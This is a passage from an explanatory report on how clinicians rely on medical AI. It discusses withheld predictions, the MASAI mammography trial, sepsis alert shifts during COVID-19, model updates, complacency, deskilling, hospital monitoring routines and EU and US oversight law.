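Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the order of the cases could also explain some of the difference between reading with and without AI. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both AI groups, as would happen if clinicians became tired or hurried. Misses did not rise on the predictions the model mostly got right, which is some evidence against that explanation, but the model's help could have hidden some loss of care. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. There, hiding the predictions roughly halved false-positive diagnoses but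 did not reduce misses.

Experience with decision support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included a larger share of physicians, so the difference is weak evidence that experience helps.

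### When hiding a prediction is worthwhile

The researchers knew which predictions were wrong when they chose what to hide. A real abstention rule would miss some wrong predictions and hide some right ones. Hiding right ones also takes away useful help, since clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% to 86% when they saw predictions that were mostly right.

By these figures, hiding 100 mostly wrong predictions gains about 9 correct diagnoses, and hiding 100 mostly right ones loses about 6. A rule therefore improves accuracy only if more than about 40% of the predictions it hides are of the mostly wrong kind. This threshold is much higher than the 10% chance of error in the earlier example of Chow's rule because these clinicians made the final decision and could reject wrong predictions. It would be even higher if misses did more harm than false positives.

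The experiment was also a survey that took about 20 minutes, with no patient at risk. On a ward, a doctor who gets no prediction can examine the patient again or order a test, which might prevent some of the misses, although a doctor with ten other patients waiting might do neither.

### One answer or several

In an earlier experiment, people were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred. For *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a deferral rule had referred to humans, chosen so that the AI was right on half. Participants were not told that the AI had deferred on every photograph. Depending on the photograph, they saw a deferral notice, the AI's prediction, both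 or neither.

| Accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice helped, but showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy on average. Without a notice, showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the AI was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when the AI was right. People already agreed with the AI on about 70% of the photographs it got right, which left fewer mistakes to correct. The study also used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which makes showing them look somewhat more harmful than it would be in use. The AI was right on 58% of all the photographs the rule deferred, and at that rate the average loss would shrink from about 1.8 points to 0.7. The approximate figures are calculated from averages in the paper.

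Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each photograph. Each participant saw the notice on only half the photographs, so the benefit might fade in a queue where every case has been deferred and the notice no longer makes any case stand out.

The number of answers probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. With one yes-or-no question, hiding the prediction removes all of the AI's output, and people can infer from the notice only that the photograph is difficult. With three possible diagnoses, hiding one score leaves the other two on the screen, and a clinician can easily take the missing score as a reason to favour the other diagnoses. The main results for the photographs also combine missed animals and false sightings into one accuracy figure, which could hide a shift like the one among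 clinicians.

A missing score from a sepsis model could also mislead a nurse. The model gives one answer per patient, much as in the animal task, but the nurse often sees a list of patients, most of whom have scores.

### One radiologist or two in Swedish breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, is the largest trial of using AI to divide work among clinicians. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI-supported procedure. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also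 marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display these marks only after their own reading.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the sensitivity and specificity come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The number of readings fell by 44%, the same reduction that ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results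 in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports from the 2023 interim analysis.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial still met its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened.

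Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening; the fall in interval cancers, of 11, contributed less. Many of the additional cancers might therefore not have come to light within two years. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding these early could well help the women, although some of the tumours might never have caused harm.

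The advantage in detection seems to have grown during the trial. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, compared with 6.4 and 5.0 over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the AI and come to trust it more, but a change this small could be due to chance.

MASAI tested how to allocate radiologists' time, not what happens when an AI abstains. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the trial did not hide doubtful scores. It also assigned second readers to the mammograms with the highest risk of cancer, which are not necessarily those the AI was most likely to get wrong. For example, an obvious tumour would get two readers, but a subtle cancer with a score of 3 would get only one.

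The researchers wanted the AI's scores to make radiologists more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low ones, whereas abstention is meant to remove the AI's influence from a case. The trial changed the number of readers and the information they had at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The trial shows that experienced radiologists can work with an AI risk score without following it blindly. They were told to recall women in about the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, so a programme with newer staff may get different results. The trial also tested only one AI product in one country.

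### What to test before launch

A hospital that plans to withhold some predictions should test on its own staff what to display instead. It could randomly assign clinicians to see a blank space, the words "no score", or a fuller message such as "No score because there is no blood count yet. This does not mean low risk." It should compare how many patients with the disease each group misses, since a comprehension question did not prevent misses in the experiment on respiratory failure. For a tool that covers several diagnoses, the hospital could also test hiding all of a patient's scores when one is withheld. This would remove the contrast between conditions with and without a score, but it would also hide correct predictions. In that experiment, the 23 patients with a hidden prediction had 41 other predictions, which the model mostly got right.

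Miss rates are hard to measure after launch because few patients have both the disease and a withheld score. A team would need about 300 patients who need treatment in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42%. If 4% of patients have sepsis and the model withholds its score for a tenth of those, the team would find 300 among about 75,000 patients. Asking clinicians to judge selected past cases is much faster, although several answers from the same clinician provide less information than the same number from different clinicians. Half of the clinicians should see the cases without AI last, so that the effect of fatigue isn't mistaken for the effect of the message.

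Routine records could also hide missed cases of sepsis. If a doctor takes a missing score as reassurance and doesn't treat the patient, the usual research definition won't count that patient as a case. To find these misses, someone would have to review the charts of a sample of untreated patients whose scores the model withheld.

The hospital should also time the work, because the cases an AI passes on tend to take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a difficult photograph takes 5 to 10 seconds and an easy one takes 1 second. Their rule passed on only 1% of photographs, but at those speeds, that 1% would take up 5% to 9% of the time needed to review them all. If an AI clears 63% of mammograms and the rest take twice as long to read as the cleared ones, it saves 46% of the radiologists' time. The 44% reduction in MASAI was in the number of readings rather than the time spent on them.

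People's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred ones. Volunteers who labelled ordinary Serengeti photographs were right about 96% of the time, while the people in the experiment were right on only 58% of the deferred photographs when they had no message. These were different people, and the researchers deliberately included many photographs that the AI got wrong, but most of the gap is probably because the deferred photographs were harder.

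Reading only difficult cases for hours could also tire clinicians and cause more errors. MASAI didn't test this, because its radiologists still read all the easy mammograms. A hospital could run test sessions as long as a normal shift, compare errors in the first and last hours, and see whether mixing in some easy cases helps.

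## Keeping reliance calibrated after the model goes live

Tests before launch show how clinicians work with one version of a model, on the patients the hospital had at the time. After launch, the vendor may update the model, the mix of patients may change, and clinicians may lose practice working without it. Any of these changes can leave clinicians relying on the model in the wrong cases, even if they knew when to rely on it at the start.

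### Automation surprise

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its users did not expect because they misunderstand how it works or what state it is in. The term comes from a 1997 chapter on airline cockpits by Sarter, Woods and Billings. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes pilots asking questions such as "What is it doing now?"

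*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The recommended setting for the approach was speed mode, in which the autothrottle holds the airspeed. To get it, both pilots had to switch off their flight directors, which show them how to steer. The pilot switched his off and assumed the co-pilot would do the same, but the co-pilot left his on. When the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft went into open descent mode, in which the autothrottle doesn't control the speed. The aircraft came down short of the runway.

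Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, not the displays, which sometimes left too little time to recover.

They report similar patterns in studies of physicians using computer systems in critical care. A sepsis model can meet all three conditions. It rescores patients automatically every few minutes, nurses may not know which results it needs, and a single number gives little indication of its own reliability. The best-documented case is the first hour of a visit, when version 2 of Epic's model is unreliable without a blood count. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw blood and process that test. A doctor who moves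 to a hospital with a slower laboratory will therefore see more unreliable scores, and nothing on the screen will show this.

Missing data could also lower a score without anyone noticing. Suppose a model treats a missing lactate result as normal, and a high lactate multiplies the odds of sepsis by 3.3. A patient with a high lactate who would score 25% with the result on record would score about 9% without it. If a laboratory renames the test and the model stops receiving the results, it will score every patient with a high lactate too low. This example is hypothetical, and the evidence on Epic's model shows that early scores vary too much, not that they are too low.

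Aircraft designers have made it harder for pilots to miss some changes in what the autopilot is doing. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades because its crew, busy with a faulty indicator light, hadn't noticed that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. Sheridan and Nadler report that most autopilots now give a warning when they disconnect, and that the warning lasts several seconds or until the pilot responds. Similarly, when a model stops receiving laboratory results, a hospital could replace the outdated score with a message saying so.

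### When COVID-19 arrived

The patients a model is used on can change even if the model doesn't. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
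|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. If none of the patients missing from the later count had had an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9% to about 14%. The further rise to 21% came from 410 additional alerts a day.

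The study did not measure accuracy, so these extra alerts may have been no less accurate than earlier ones. Many of the new patients were seriously ill. But even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections. The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported that they were getting too many.

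### When a more accurate update makes decisions worse

An update can improve the AI and still make clinicians' decisions worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, by Bansal and colleagues, explains that users learn where the old version is reliable, but that the new version may fail in some of those cases.

The AI in the reliance example was right on 97% of 800 common cases and 62% of 200 uncommon ones. Clinicians who followed it only on the common cases reached 93.6% accuracy. Suppose an updated model is right on 92% of each kind.

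| | AI alone | Clinicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| New version, clinicians keep their old habits | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| New version, clinicians follow it everywhere | 92.0% | 92.0% |

After the update, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points at first, because clinicians still trust the AI on common cases, where it now makes more errors, and still overrule it on uncommon cases, where it is now better than they are. Even after they adjust, they do worse than before the update, because the old version's strength on common cases complemented their own strength on uncommon ones, and the new version complements them less.

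Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility by how many of the old version's correct answers the new one also gets right. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates and proposed adding a penalty for new errors during training. The penalty can lower accuracy, so a developer has to choose how much to give up.

Epic's sepsis model improved much more from version 1 to version 2 than the model in the example did. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, with both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2. The main risk after this update is therefore underreliance. A nurse who learned to dismiss version 1's alerts has reason to take version 2's more seriously, but the sites changed nothing in the workflow except the model behind the alerts.

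Habits formed on version 1 could still mislead clinicians in the other direction. A score of 10 was above the alert threshold in the 2021 Michigan study of version 1 but is below 14, the score at which version 2 catches 60% of sepsis cases there. A doctor used to the old scale might worry about the wrong patients. Epic's warning about early scores without a blood count applies only to version 2, so experience with version 1 wouldn't have taught anyone to ignore those scores.

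Two versions of a model can have equal sensitivity but catch different patients. If each flags 60 of the same 100 patients with sepsis, version 2 could miss up to 40 of the 60 that version 1 caught. A hospital that runs both versions on the same patients can count these new misses and look for a pattern before it tells staff that the model has improved.

### Steady automation and divided attention

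People may also check an AI less carefully once its behaviour becomes familiar. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of this effect, often called complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Twenty-four adults used a flight simulator in twelve ten-minute blocks. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in each block, and participants had to catch any that the automation missed. In one group the automation was steady, catching 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the second group it alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups therefore averaged 4.5 missed faults per block.

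The group whose automation changed in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while detection stayed low in the group with steady automation. The difference was significant from the second block onwards. The steady automation's level of reliability made no significant difference, so people were slow to notice its failures even when it missed 7 faults in 16. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still did worse than the other group.

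In the 1993 paper, participants monitored very well when they had no other task. Ward nurses nearly always have other tasks, so the result could apply to them, although a simulator with several failures every ten minutes is very different from a ward. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Varying a clinical model's reliability on purpose would make no sense, but a hospital shouldn't assume that clinicians will notice the model's failures just because they have used it for years.

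*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a related problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators with the rest, often without much support. Operators have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill, but the automation has taken away their practice. The better the automation works, the less often they take over, so operators of the most successful systems may need the most training.

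A breast screening system that clears the easy mammograms leaves the harder ones to radiologists by design. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't watch for rare events for long, so designers add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Hospitals have the same problem. If a sepsis model stops receiving data and sends no alerts, staff may think it's just a quiet day.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

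The most direct clinical evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI. Endoscopists found an adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward.

The study compared two periods, so lost skill is only one possible explanation. The patients or the workload might also have changed. In Norwegian data, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56.4% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, and in 29.7% of those with symptoms. At those rates, moving 22% of patients from the first group to the second would produce a 6-point fall. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the result. Endoscopists may also have become used to letting the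 AI search for them, a habit they might lose after a few weeks without it.

The Norwegian figures come from a later trial with a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

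| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment, their odds of finding a polyp afterwards were almost the same as before AI. They seemed to keep some of the gain in the unadjusted results, but their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition associated with finding fewer polyps. Among experienced endoscopists, the odds after AI were 7% lower than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish fall corresponds to about 27% lower odds, so a loss that large is unlikely in this group.

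However, the two studies may have measured different skills. The Norwegian trial left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. In another colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, most of AI's benefit came from finding small adenomas, including those of 5 mm or less. If endoscopists lost the habit of looking for the smallest polyps, the Norwegian measure would hardly show it.

The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have depended on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced ones used it for an average of only about 93 colonoscopies each, and three of them did 25 or fewer after it was removed. They were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and there was no comparison group that never used AI.

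In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better quality measures in later colonoscopies by trainees who had learned with AI, but they studied only six endoscopists. Clinicians could plausibly lose skill from using AI, but it is unclear how much or for how long.

A hospital can check for loss of skill by measuring clinicians' performance without AI at regular intervals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, so it would have to pool results across a department. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Radiologists could get similar practice by reading some mammograms before seeing the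 AI's output.

### How a successful alert can look false

The effects that make silent mode necessary before launch can also distort a model's accuracy figures afterwards. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. The model flags 50 of them and 150 other patients, so its sensitivity is 62.5% and its PPV is 25%.

Suppose early treatment prevents organ failure in 20 of the 50. Those 20 never meet the definition of sepsis, so the records show 60 cases, of which the model flagged 30. Sensitivity appears to fall to 50% and PPV to 15%, although the model is the same and 20 patients are better off. If the vendor retrains the model on these records, the new version may give such patients low scores and stop producing the alerts that helped them.

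Suppose the alerts also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 20 of the other 150 patients, who then meet the definition. The two errors would cancel out, and the records would again show 80 cases, a sensitivity of 62.5% and a PPV of 25%.

The sepsis rate can therefore stay stable, as it did after the switch to version 2, even when alerts distort the records in both directions. Wong and colleagues note that the problem has no standard solution. Physicians could review the charts of patients who were treated soon after an alert but never met the definition, and judge whether they had an infection. A hospital introducing a new model could also switch on the alerts ward by ward in random order, as the SCREEN trial did, and use the wards where alerts are still off for comparison.

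### A monitoring routine

A hospital needs some checks that give quick results and others that show whether patients and clinicians are doing well. The limits in the table are examples, and a hospital should adjust them to its own data.

| Check | When | A result that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with an alert, by unit | Daily | 50% above its usual level for a week, or no alerts for several hours on a busy unit |
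| Sensitivity and PPV, by patient group | Every few months | Sensitivity 10 points lower than at launch |
| Chart review of a sample of alerts | Monthly | Overridden alerts prove true as often as accepted ones |
| Test cases with known AI errors | Twice a year and after updates | Clinicians accept more wrong advice than before |
| Version, threshold and data feeds | At every change | Staff have received no notice |

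The alert share is useful because it doesn't depend on outcomes. In the 24 hospitals, it passed the 50% limit in the week starting 14 days after the first COVID-19 case, when the number of alerts had risen by only about 9%. An unusually low share matters just as much, because it may mean the model has stopped receiving data.

Changes in error rates take longer to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, a hospital needs about 385 sepsis cases in each period it compares. At the rates in the study by Wong and colleagues, Michigan would see that many cases in just over a month and MetroHealth in about two and a half months. MetroHealth would need about 13 months for a group with a fifth of its sepsis cases, so it would have to monitor small groups by reviewing individual missed cases.

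Override rates mean little unless someone checks what happened to the patients. If 13% of all alerts are true and 13% of overridden alerts are too, clinicians are no better than chance at choosing which to override. If only 5% of overridden alerts are true, clinicians have some ability to tell true alerts from false ones. Reviewers have to read the charts, because the usual definition of sepsis leaves out untreated patients. They should also read the charts of some patients who had no alert.

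Test cases let the hospital measure how clinicians respond to wrong advice without waiting for errors on the ward. The set should include old cases the model got right, so the team can see which ones a new version gets wrong. Clinicians should work through the cases in a separate session. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures during normal work, because operators would then stop trusting it.

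A notice of change should say what clinicians need to do differently. "We have upgraded the sepsis model" is less useful than "Alerts are now right about twice as often. Ignore any score from the first hour if there is no blood count." If the scale has changed, the notice should also say which scores now require action.

The hospital should decide before launch when it will switch the alerts off and who can do so at night. Switching them off is risky because staff may have come to depend on them, and people in the flight simulator still missed more faults after steady automation had stopped. The hospital therefore needs to tell staff at once that the alerts are off and provide a substitute, such as regular checks of vital signs by an outreach team. The model can keep running in silent mode so that the team can find out what went wrong.

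### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on it too much), override its output and stop it. Developers must also supply instructions that describe its accuracy and known limits. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

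These duties cover AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, so hospitals should check which date is in force.

US federal rules emphasize disclosure more. A 2024 health department rule requires developers of certified electronic records to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the training data and tests of validity and fairness. This requirement took effect in January 2025, but the department proposed removing it at the end of that year, so its current status also needs checking. A separate anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from decision tools that use characteristics such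 as race, sex or age.

US federal law has no general duty of human oversight like the one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but it exempts some decision software from medical device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Neither the EU Act nor these US rules expressly require a hospital to measure how often its clinicians follow wrong advice.
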